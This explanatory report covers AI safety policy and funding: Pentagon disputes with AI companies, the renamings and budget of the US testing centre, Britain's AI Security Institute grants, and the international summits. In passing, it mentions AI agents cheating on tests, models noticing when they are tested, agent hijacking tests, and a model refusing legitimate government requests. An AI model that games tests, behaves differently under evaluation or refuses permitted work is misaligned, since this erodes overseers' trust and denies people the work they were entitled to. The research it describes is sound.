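Google had removed its own limits a year earlier, without a public ultimatum. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, but these terms allow military work that the old pledge excluded.

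OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to the American military that November. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on both classified and unclassified military networks.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected similar principles on domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that existing law and policy already contained them. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". The two companies' stated principles were close, but a limit tied to current law can disappear if Congress or the courts allow a new kind of surveillance, while Anthropic's would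 remain until the company agreed to change it.

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. This is a race dynamic in which the customer chooses the winner, so a supplier that insists on a limit loses the contract to one that doesn't, and the customer still gets the use it wanted. The limit has more force if competitors also insist on it, or if the supplier's product is so much better that the customer will accept the terms.

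### Whether race talk has lowered military safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that AI safety researchers share the blame for weak military standards. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, begins with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should estimate a risk but society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

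Engineers can test a system against a numerical limit on failures. One common scale has four levels of reliability for safety equipment. At the lowest, the equipment fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. Nobody has agreed comparable limits for AI. In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, American models complied with 8% of malicious requests, a failure rate that would meet only the lowest level. This comparison makes the models look safer than they are, because an attacker can keep trying.

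Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards, testing a model's general abilities or looking for harmful answers and calling the result evidence of safety. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. A model that does well on puzzles may still be useless for identifying targets. Fear of an arms race and of human extinction makes these weaker tests seem acceptable, because falling behind sounds worse than using an unreliable system. Khlaaf and Myers West think relying on such tests could weaken the United States against China, since unreliable models give an enemy more to attack.

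Hegseth's strategy, published nine months later, supports the arms-race part of this argument. It describes military AI as a race and treats testing rules as obstacles to winning. The evidence about existential risk is much weaker. The strategy does not mention extinction, and it dismisses "utopian idealism". Anthropic, which talks about catastrophic risk more than most AI companies, was the one asking for a higher standard of reliability before AI could choose targets. But it has also encouraged military adoption. In his statement, Amodei called using AI to defend democracies a matter of "existential importance" and boasted that Anthropic was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks.

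Defence officials have not answered the paper directly, but they broadly favour adopting AI faster. Michael believes the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. Hegseth's strategy calls for giving systems to soldiers early, collecting their comments within days and improving the systems faster than an enemy can adapt. This can work well for software that drafts reports, but it is a poor way to discover that a weapon misidentifies civilians, because the first failure may kill people.

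Officials have a better argument when safeguards stop a system from doing its job. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. If a military model refused an urgent request, people could die. This risk supports testing a model for the job it will do, which Khlaaf and Myers West also want.

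Safety researchers can reply that traditional engineering misses some of the dangers they study. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, it has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, so someone has to test for that ability separately. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, unlike a brake. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability tests can be useful when combined with systematic safety thinking, but they object to using the tests as proof that a system is fit for a particular military task.

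### Rules on use and money for research

The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits did not stop the government from funding reliability research. Seven months before the break with Anthropic, the AI Action Plan proposed what became AI Forge, and DARPA launched it three months after the break. An official can want both fewer limits and more reliability research, since better research makes it easier to use AI without restrictions.

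The sums still suggest that adoption has the higher priority. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to help the Pentagon use AI was worth up to $200 million, more than four times what it would cost to fund one AI Forge project of the largest size for each of the 15 challenges. The first figure is a ceiling and the second is a hypothetical total, so neither shows what the government actually spent. The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's offer of joint research also suggests that adoption came first, if Amodei described it accurately. The research could have addressed the company's main objection to autonomous weapons, but Hegseth insisted on the contract term instead.

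Google's case is evidence about rules on use, but it provides little evidence about research. The pledge restricted what the company would build, and removing it did not cut or create a safety budget. A company can sell AI for weapons while spending more to make it reliable, and refusing military work does not require it to spend anything on safety.

But a fight over rules can interrupt research. The National Nuclear Security Administration was Anthropic's partner on the nuclear filter. After Trump's order, the agency issued stop-work orders to the company and told its own teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI.

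## How changes of policy in Washington reach safety budgets

President Trump's order against Anthropic halted some of the company's joint work with the nuclear weapons agency without a vote in Congress. Expanding safety research is harder for a president, because only Congress can provide new money. The presidency has changed hands once since 2023. In that time, the government's main AI testing centre has had two name changes and several leaders, but its budget has hardly changed.

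### From an election to a research grant

A new president can act within hours by executive order, which directs how federal agencies use the powers and money they already have. Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress can override an executive order with a law, but it seldom does, because the president can veto it.

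The department in charge then decides what its officials will work on and who will lead them. CAISI is part of NIST. The Senate must approve NIST's director but not CAISI's, and Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre. The commerce secretary can therefore rename it or change its duties without Congress's approval.

The budget takes longer. The federal fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The president sent Congress a request for that fiscal year in April 2026. The House and Senate each write a bill and then have to agree on one text. If they are late, they usually pass a stopgap law that continues spending at about the previous year's rate.

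Congress can also authorise spending, which only sets an amount that it may provide later. A 2022 law authorised $18.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing. The president requested $4 billion, and even the more generous of the two bills in Congress would provide less than half the authorised sum.

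Even after Congress funds an agency, the agency can advertise grants late, turn down more applicants or leave funds unspent. Congress can respond by demanding reports and writing stricter conditions into the next bill, but that does not help a professor who has to pay a research assistant this month.

### Four periods since 2016

| Period | Governing documents | What they provide on safety | Body in charge | Money |
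|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | Obama's AI research plan (2016), Trump's first AI order (2019), National AI Initiative Act (2021) | Research on safe and secure AI; voluntary guidance on risks | White House science office, with NIST and the NSF | No separate budget for testing models |
| 2023–2024 | Biden's AI order (October 2023) | Compulsory reports on companies' safety tests; new government testing methods | AI Safety Institute, part of NIST | Up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024; a $20 million NSF grant programme |
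| January 2025 to spring 2026 | Trump's new AI order (January 2025), AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Dominance in AI as the main goal; national security tests and reliability research | CAISI, part of NIST | Up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
| Since spring 2026 | AI Action Plan, confidential testing framework (August), accord with AI companies (September) | Voluntary tests and self-policing by companies | CAISI, reporting informally to the White House, and the NSA | Still about $10 million for CAISI, with $27–28 million requested for fiscal 2027; AI Forge grants of up to $3 million each |

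AI safety was not a partisan subject between 2016 and 2019. The Obama administration's 2016 research plan made safe and secure AI one of its seven strategies and included a passage on long-term safety and aligning AI with human values. Trump's first administration kept the strategy when it updated the plan in 2019. His executive order on AI that year also directed NIST to plan for technical standards for reliable and trustworthy systems.

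Congress then gave NIST a more lasting job through the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and required it to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST published the framework two years later, under Biden. Trump's Action Plan kept it but called for NIST to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that used the revised framework as a checklist would not be reminded to test for misinformation, but it would still have a federal guide to AI risk.

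### CAISI's mandate and its three names

The AI Safety Institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. Its work also covered synthetic content and other social harms.

The institute had a small budget even under Biden, who created it. Congress had provided up to $10 million for it that March. Biden asked for nearly $50 million more for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, but Congress never passed a full set of new budgets for that year. NIST planned to put $10 million of its existing research funds into AI.

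Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, shortly after Trump returned to office. In March, NIST changed its agreements with the institute's outside research partners. Wired reported that the new version no longer mentioned "AI safety," "responsible AI" or "AI fairness," dropped a request for help tracing the origin of synthetic content, and added a goal of strengthening America's position in AI.

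This instruction affected which problems outsiders could work on with the government. It did not directly cut anyone's grant, because under a cooperative research agreement a federal laboratory can share its staff, equipment and data with a partner but cannot pay the partner. A university team that studied unfair hiring software, for example, had less reason to join, but it kept whatever funding it already had. A year later, the partnership had more than 290 member organisations, according to a presentation by NIST (2026).

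Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would test commercial AI for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign systems, and oppose foreign rules it considered too burdensome for American companies.

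The Action Plan gave NIST a lot of work, naming it in over 25 of more than 90 recommendations. By March 2026, CAISI had five areas of focus, none of which mentioned safety: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries.

CAISI's projects had changed less than that list suggests. NIST's presentation describes tests for chemical, biological and cyber dangers, run with other agencies through a task force the Biden administration had set up in November 2024. To measure how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent, CAISI staff had built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They had also published research on how AI agents cheat on tests, a topic close to alignment research. The change of mandate mainly affected work on social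 harms.

### A centre without a permanent leader

In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The acting director is now Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed in May as head of NIST. He also has to run NIST, which has more than 2,000 people.

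By November the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The word "safety", dropped in the previous renaming, was still absent. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

The administration had also recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in the story that ABC News carried. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

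A White House that relied on the centre's tests would have a reason to pay for more of them, but also more opportunities to influence the results. The informality is a problem in either case, because Congress can summon the head of NIST and ask why a report changed, whereas White House advisers often decline to testify. Because the centre no longer publishes its reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change.

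### Ten million dollars, and proposals for more

For fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, as Federal Budget IQ reported. Of this, "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. The $10 million was a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI less without breaking the instruction. According to ABC News, even the full $10 million is about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart receives.

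In April 2026, a coalition wrote to Congress asking for more funding (ARI, 2026). It included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), two universities, the business software company Workday and safety organisations such as FAR.AI. The signatories mentioned the risks of AI, but they argued mainly that better testing would help the United States keep its lead.

Trump's own budget request that month would have raised CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* by NIST's budget officials, Gates and Szakal (2026). The House Science Committee's briefing gives the new total as $27 million, apparently because the officials counted an inflation adjustment of about $1 million as CAISI's and the committee did not.

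The administration wanted to cut almost everything at NIST except AI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists AI as the only programme to receive an increase, with 34 new positions on top of the existing 93. Quantum research would lose $29.5 million, biotechnology $20.4 million and cybersecurity $4.5 million.

About $11 million of the new money the administration requested for CAISI would pay for tests of AI systems' abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Two months after the request, the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop publishing evaluations.

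In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would establish the centre in law by amending the National AI Initiative Act. A future commerce secretary could then not simply abolish the centre. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than the president had requested for the first year. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman,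 Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but wanted to settle the figure later.

Because Obernolte withdrew the amendment, no member had to vote on the $100 million. The unanimous vote shows that both parties wanted the centre to exist. It is weaker evidence that they would pay for it, since the bill provides no money.

### The budget for 2027

Congress had not agreed on a budget for fiscal 2027 by 19 November 2026, when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the negotiations. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. The proposals for the two main civilian agencies that support AI safety research were far apart:

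| Agency | Fiscal 2026 law | President's 2027 request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.83 billion |
| NIST | $1.85 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.30 billion | $1.1 billion |

NIST's total budget is a poor guide to its research funding. The request would cut the total by 54%, but the 2026 total included $663 million for projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them construction. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, would fall by about 14%, from $844 million to $729 million.

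The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the president proposed, even though its total for NIST is much higher than his. Almost all the extra money would go to local projects and a programme that advises small manufacturers. A member of Congress could vote for this slightly deeper cut to the laboratories and still truthfully claim to have rejected the president's cut to NIST.

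Neither NIST's table of the House bill nor the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives a figure for CAISI. Congress usually puts such details in a separate explanatory statement, as it did with CAISI's amount in 2026. Until Congress passes a new budget, the centre has to plan on roughly $10 million, and it would be rash to hire 34 people for jobs that may never be funded.

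### How CAISI compares with federal spending on AI

The government spends far more on using and advancing AI than on CAISI. A July 2025 tax and spending law provided $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and $115 million to use AI to speed up nuclear security work, together more than 26 times CAISI's annual budget. The NSF has requested $655 million for AI research in 2027, about 65 times CAISI's budget.

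In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion to promote AI in science. CAISI's $10 million is 0.2% of that, and the $27 million request would be about 0.5%. But Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, so much of it may be repurposed from existing funds. The pledge also covers the use of AI in fields such as physics, which does not necessarily make frontier models more capable.

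These comparisons understate federal spending on safety research, because CAISI is only one part of it. DARPA pays for reliability research, the NSF has made safety grants, and the NSA's budget for testing models is secret. A full comparison would have to include those figures and the government's classified spending on AI capability. The public figures still show that the main civilian testing centre has a very small budget.

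### Grants for safety research

The NSF began its most explicit safety grant programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023. The programme offered $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy, for research on keeping machine-learning systems safe in unfamiliar conditions. The NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first round.

AI Forge is the closest successor and could turn out larger, but it had no projects under way yet, so a researcher who needed a salary in 2026 could not count on it.

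Most academics who study safety also depend on general grants from the NSF, the largest federal funder of university research in computer science. Under the president's 2027 request, the NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. If every proposal had the same independent chance, a researcher who submitted three would see the chance of winning at least one grant fall from 45% to 20%. The NSF's spending on AI would also fall below its 2025 level, although the administration calls AI a priority.

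A government can create a new safety programme while making it harder for universities to employ the people who would apply to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations* (James, 2026) calculates that the FY2027 budget request would cut the science agencies in the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) spending bill by 31%. The request would also eliminate the National Science Foundation's directorate for social and economic sciences, which could matter to researchers who study how people use AI. The House bill takes no position on eliminating the directorate, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), while the Senate's report rejects it.

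Congress had already refused similar cuts. For fiscal 2026 the administration wanted to cut NIST's budget by $325 million, but a House subcommittee proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, as MeriTalk reported. House Republicans offered the NSF $7 billion, $3.1 billion more than Trump had requested, according to Axios (2025). The final law gave the agency $8.75 billion. A president's request is therefore a poor predictor of what an agency will receive, though a request for deep cuts may still lead a young researcher to take a job at a company.

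The administration has more control over who gets the money. In August 2025 Trump ordered senior political appointees to review discretionary grants. In April 2026 he dismissed all 22 members of the NSF's governing board. His budget office has since proposed a rule that would let appointees, rather than scientific reviewers, choose which proposals receive funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that awards would still depend on merit and that too few current proposals aimed at groundbreaking ideas.

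Giving political appointees more control over grants would make funding for safety research more sensitive to elections. An appointee who liked interpretability could fund more of it without waiting for Congress, while one who associated the word "safety" with censorship could fund less, and applicants would soon learn to avoid the word. Appointees might also gain some control over the publication of results, because new government-wide guidance would bar researchers from using federal money to publish findings unless a law required publication or an agency had approved it in advance.

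Money can also fail to reach researchers after Congress has provided it. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details. The Senate's 2027 bill would require the NSF to announce funding opportunities on time. It would also protect universities' existing rates for overhead costs, but would not block the proposed rule on appointees.

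### Whether party control decides the priority of safety

A Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025. Within five months, the US AI Safety Institute's director had left, and the institute had been renamed and was focusing much less on social harms. Technical progress does not explain those changes, since British officials saw the same progress and responded differently.

Party control does not seem to have decided the centre's budget. Congress set the same $10 million limit for fiscal 2024, when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, as for fiscal 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. Trump then asked for an increase, and a Republican proposed $100 million.

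One reason they were not is that most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Neither party has held that many seats since the institute began, so the majority has to bargain with the minority over spending. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* notes that the House wrote its 2027 bill on a partisan basis, while the Senate's committee has usually sought support from both parties. Another reason is that $10 million is so small a sum in these negotiations that few members have a reason to fight over it.

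Republicans have held the House for the institute's whole existence, so the comparison can't show what a Democratic president and Congress would spend on it together. Biden's request for nearly $50 million suggests they might have spent more. He also made that request two years before Trump made his, when models were much weaker and testing them was harder to justify.

Keeping the centre's budget at $10 million has probably also lowered the priority of safety research, because the centre has to leave more of the newer models and AI agents untested. Both parties share responsibility for this.

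The parties may have to settle CAISI's future together with the dispute over state laws. In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would make the centre permanent and add safety requirements for frontier models, but it would also override many state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). A legislator who wants a permanent federal testing centre might therefore have to give up state rules that already protect people, and Congress would still decide the centre's budget every year.

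## How Britain and other governments came to fund safety research

Britain gives UK AISI about eight times as much money as the United States gives CAISI, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American. Britain has little prospect of building the strongest AI first, so it has less to gain than the United States from cutting safety to get ahead. That may explain why safety research meets less resistance in London, but it does not explain why British taxpayers should pay for it.

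### Why a country without leading AI companies pays

A country can get much of the benefit of safety research without funding it. If American researchers publish a way to stop models from deceiving their users, British companies can use it the next day. A government that thought only of its own budget would leave such research to others and spend its money on things it cannot get from published research, such as expert staff, early access to models and a say in how other countries test them.

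Expert staff are useful to any government that buys AI or has to defend its networks against it, because they can check what companies claim, but they are hard to hire. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with drawing top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector offers.

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a new model is good at finding software flaws, early access lets British officials warn banks and hospitals before criminals can use the model.

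Britain also wants to influence decisions that others make. If an American company releases a dangerous model, it puts British people at risk, and they have no vote on American law. The AI Security Institute openly aims "to affect how AI is developed and to shape global policymaking". Its free testing software, Inspect, is a cheap way to gain some influence. Several other national institutes use it, so British decisions about how to measure a danger can spread abroad without a treaty.

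Britain also has a commercial motive for funding safety research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British industry that checks AI systems supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government calculated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, and a forecast like that helps ministers ask the Treasury for money.

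### From the Bletchley summit to the Security Institute

In spring 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That November, the government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and Andy Burnham kept it when he became prime minister in 2026.

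The AI Security Institute had £66 million for the financial year 2025–26, according to the spending plans of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025). By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). It also has priority use of publicly owned computers that cost more than £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page.

Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, less than a month after Trump took office. In a letter of 24 February to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. A new team at the institute would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as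 from their misuse, so the letter left room for alignment research.

Kyle's written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) began with economic growth, arguing that Britain could not build a large AI industry unless it reduced the risks. The timing of the name change suggests that ministers may also have wanted to please the new American administration, which disliked the word "safety". Kyle's stated reason was that AI's abilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. Both explanations fit the date, and renaming an institute is easy, so its later research is better evidence of what changed.

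### Whether alignment research shrank

The institute published a research agenda on 6 May 2025, which techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes as aimed at the hardest technical problems in AI security. That October a minister told the Lords that the institute's work still covered risks from autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In June 2026 the institute still listed alignment and control among its research areas. It also listed AI's influence on people's opinions, so it had kept at least one social question after dropping bias.

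The institute's grants are more informative than a list of topics, which does not show how many people work on each, because the institute has announced how much each of its three main programmes is worth. It first paid for research on what happens when AI fails inside systems such as energy grids and health care. That programme awarded £4 million to 20 projects, according to Cummings (2026) in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, pays for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. It is worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Alignment Project followed in July.

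| Programme | Announced | Total | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | About £4 million | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million |

Alignment therefore accounts for about three quarters of the £36 million in these programmes, and all of that money came after the renaming. Other funders supplied part of it, so the table overstates what Britain spent. The institute does not publish how its staff divide their time, and its in-house alignment work could have shrunk while the grants grew. But these figures make it hard to argue that the renaming displaced alignment research.

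### The Alignment Project

Britain launched its AI Alignment Project with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. In February 2026 OpenAI added about £5.6 million and Microsoft also contributed. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put the new total at over £27 million. Sixteen organisations now support the project, including public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

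*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the institute's funding project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The project funded just over 60 of them, or about one in 13, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. Successful applicants can also get computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* page sets out two goals: control, which means preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and designing systems that do not try. The funded work draws on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Economics is relevant because economists have long studied how an employer can get honest work from someone who knows more about the job, and people who supervise a very capable AI system would face a similar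 problem.

The UK government presented its funding of safety research as good for business. In its launch statement, it described a lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and argued that solving alignment would remove that barrier and keep Britain competitive. This argument helps a government justify safety spending when it wants growth, but it is weaker for dangers that customers never notice, as are companies' own commercial incentives.

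The project is also an exception to the free-rider argument, because its supporters are paying for published alignment research that anyone can use. Splitting the cost among 16 supporters reduces what each one pays. It also means that AI companies help fund research on the dangers of their own products, with OpenAI alone providing about a fifth of the money. That could make the institute reluctant to fund work that embarrasses a donor, although there is no public evidence that this has happened.

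The funding may not continue. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expected to reopen applications that summer, but by August its web page *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The page gave no reason, though it promised other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and should do work that nobody else could. Judging 800 applications takes time, but few public bodies have staff who could judge them well.

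### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised the story. A senior official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. The office also helped keep the American testing framework secret. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI.

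The administration soon changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, said that companies could again share models with Britain before release, based on an 11 October report in the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the reversal.

UK AISI has no legal power to make companies submit their models for testing. Parliament could give it that power, but a British law would most affect companies that wanted to sell in Britain. A company could respond by delaying its British release, and British testers would then see the model after American customers did.

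The episode did much less harm to alignment research than it could have done to testing. A mathematician with an Alignment Project grant can work on theory or on models that are already public, but nobody can test a model before release without access to it. A country that worries about decisions made in Washington therefore has a reason to fund some research that does not depend on early access, even though other countries can use the results for free.

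### What other governments provide

Canada opened its own AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its annual budget of C$10 million is less than a tenth of UK AISI's. The money was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of which was for computing power. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project lets its researchers take part in a much larger program than Canada could easily run alone.

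A government can open an AI safety institute without finding new money for safety. In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. Britain has no equivalent power. The EU's spending on expertise has been more modest. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, though the EU also supports research on trustworthy AI through its general science programmes. Legal access to a model is of limited use without people who know how to test it, and Britain's strength is in having such people.

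Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like UK AISI in ten other countries, but the announcement they cite was of a plan for a network. The members' budgets and duties also vary so much that the number of institutes is a poor measure of how much research they do.

### How the summits moved from safety to adoption

At Bletchley in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The countries promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and commissioned a scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Leading companies also agreed that governments should test their models before release, which became the basis of UK AISI's access to those models.

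The Seoul summit of May 2024 did the most to organise safety research. Ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety and to link their institutes. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Britain announced its first research grants at the summit. But South Korea, the host, had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda.

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and the EU announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion. Bengio's team had published its first full report in time for the meeting, but the final statement added little on safety research. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain did not, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity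 rather than safety, while the British government complained that the statement contained too little on national security. Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that supported secure and trustworthy AI but dealt mostly with access, skills and economic growth. It offered safety researchers a voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks. Two months earlier, the network of institutes had replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

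This shift came partly from who attended the summits. Many of the countries that joined after Bletchley have no frontier companies and little computing power, and they reasonably want to know when they will get the benefits of AI. The hosts also had industries to promote. Technical cooperation continued through the institutes and Bengio's reports, but governments gave it no large joint research budget.

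Safety returned to the top of Britain's agenda at the end of 2026. On 30 November, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked for human control of AI, openness about risks and checks by independent experts. UK AISI is to draft international standards for discussion and offer its expertise to other countries. The compact is still a proposal, and it would need support from governments that preferred to talk about investment at the last two summits.

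### Whether safety gained priority in the British budget

Until October 2026, British spending plans pointed to a slight fall in priority. In its 2025 plan, DSIT gave the institute £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, down from £66 million, and described this as enough to maintain current operations. Inflation would reduce the value of that funding further. Over the same period, the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, would rise from £8.8 billion to nearly £10 billion a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The AI plan also included up to £500 million for a unit to back British AI.

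Then, on 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that the Chancellor, John Healey, had promised the institute another £120 million. The announcement did not break the sum down by year. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025–26. By comparison, Healey gave an extra £60 million to the fund that invests in British AI companies and put £165 million into protection against biological threats.

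Healey presented the package as a matter of jobs, growth and national security, but he also raised the safety institute's budget. His reason for the increase is less clear. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The White House had also just shown how easily it could interrupt British testing, and HM Treasury promised to cut dependence on other countries. The security incidents and the White House's action both came within a few months of the decision, so the timing does not show which prompted it.

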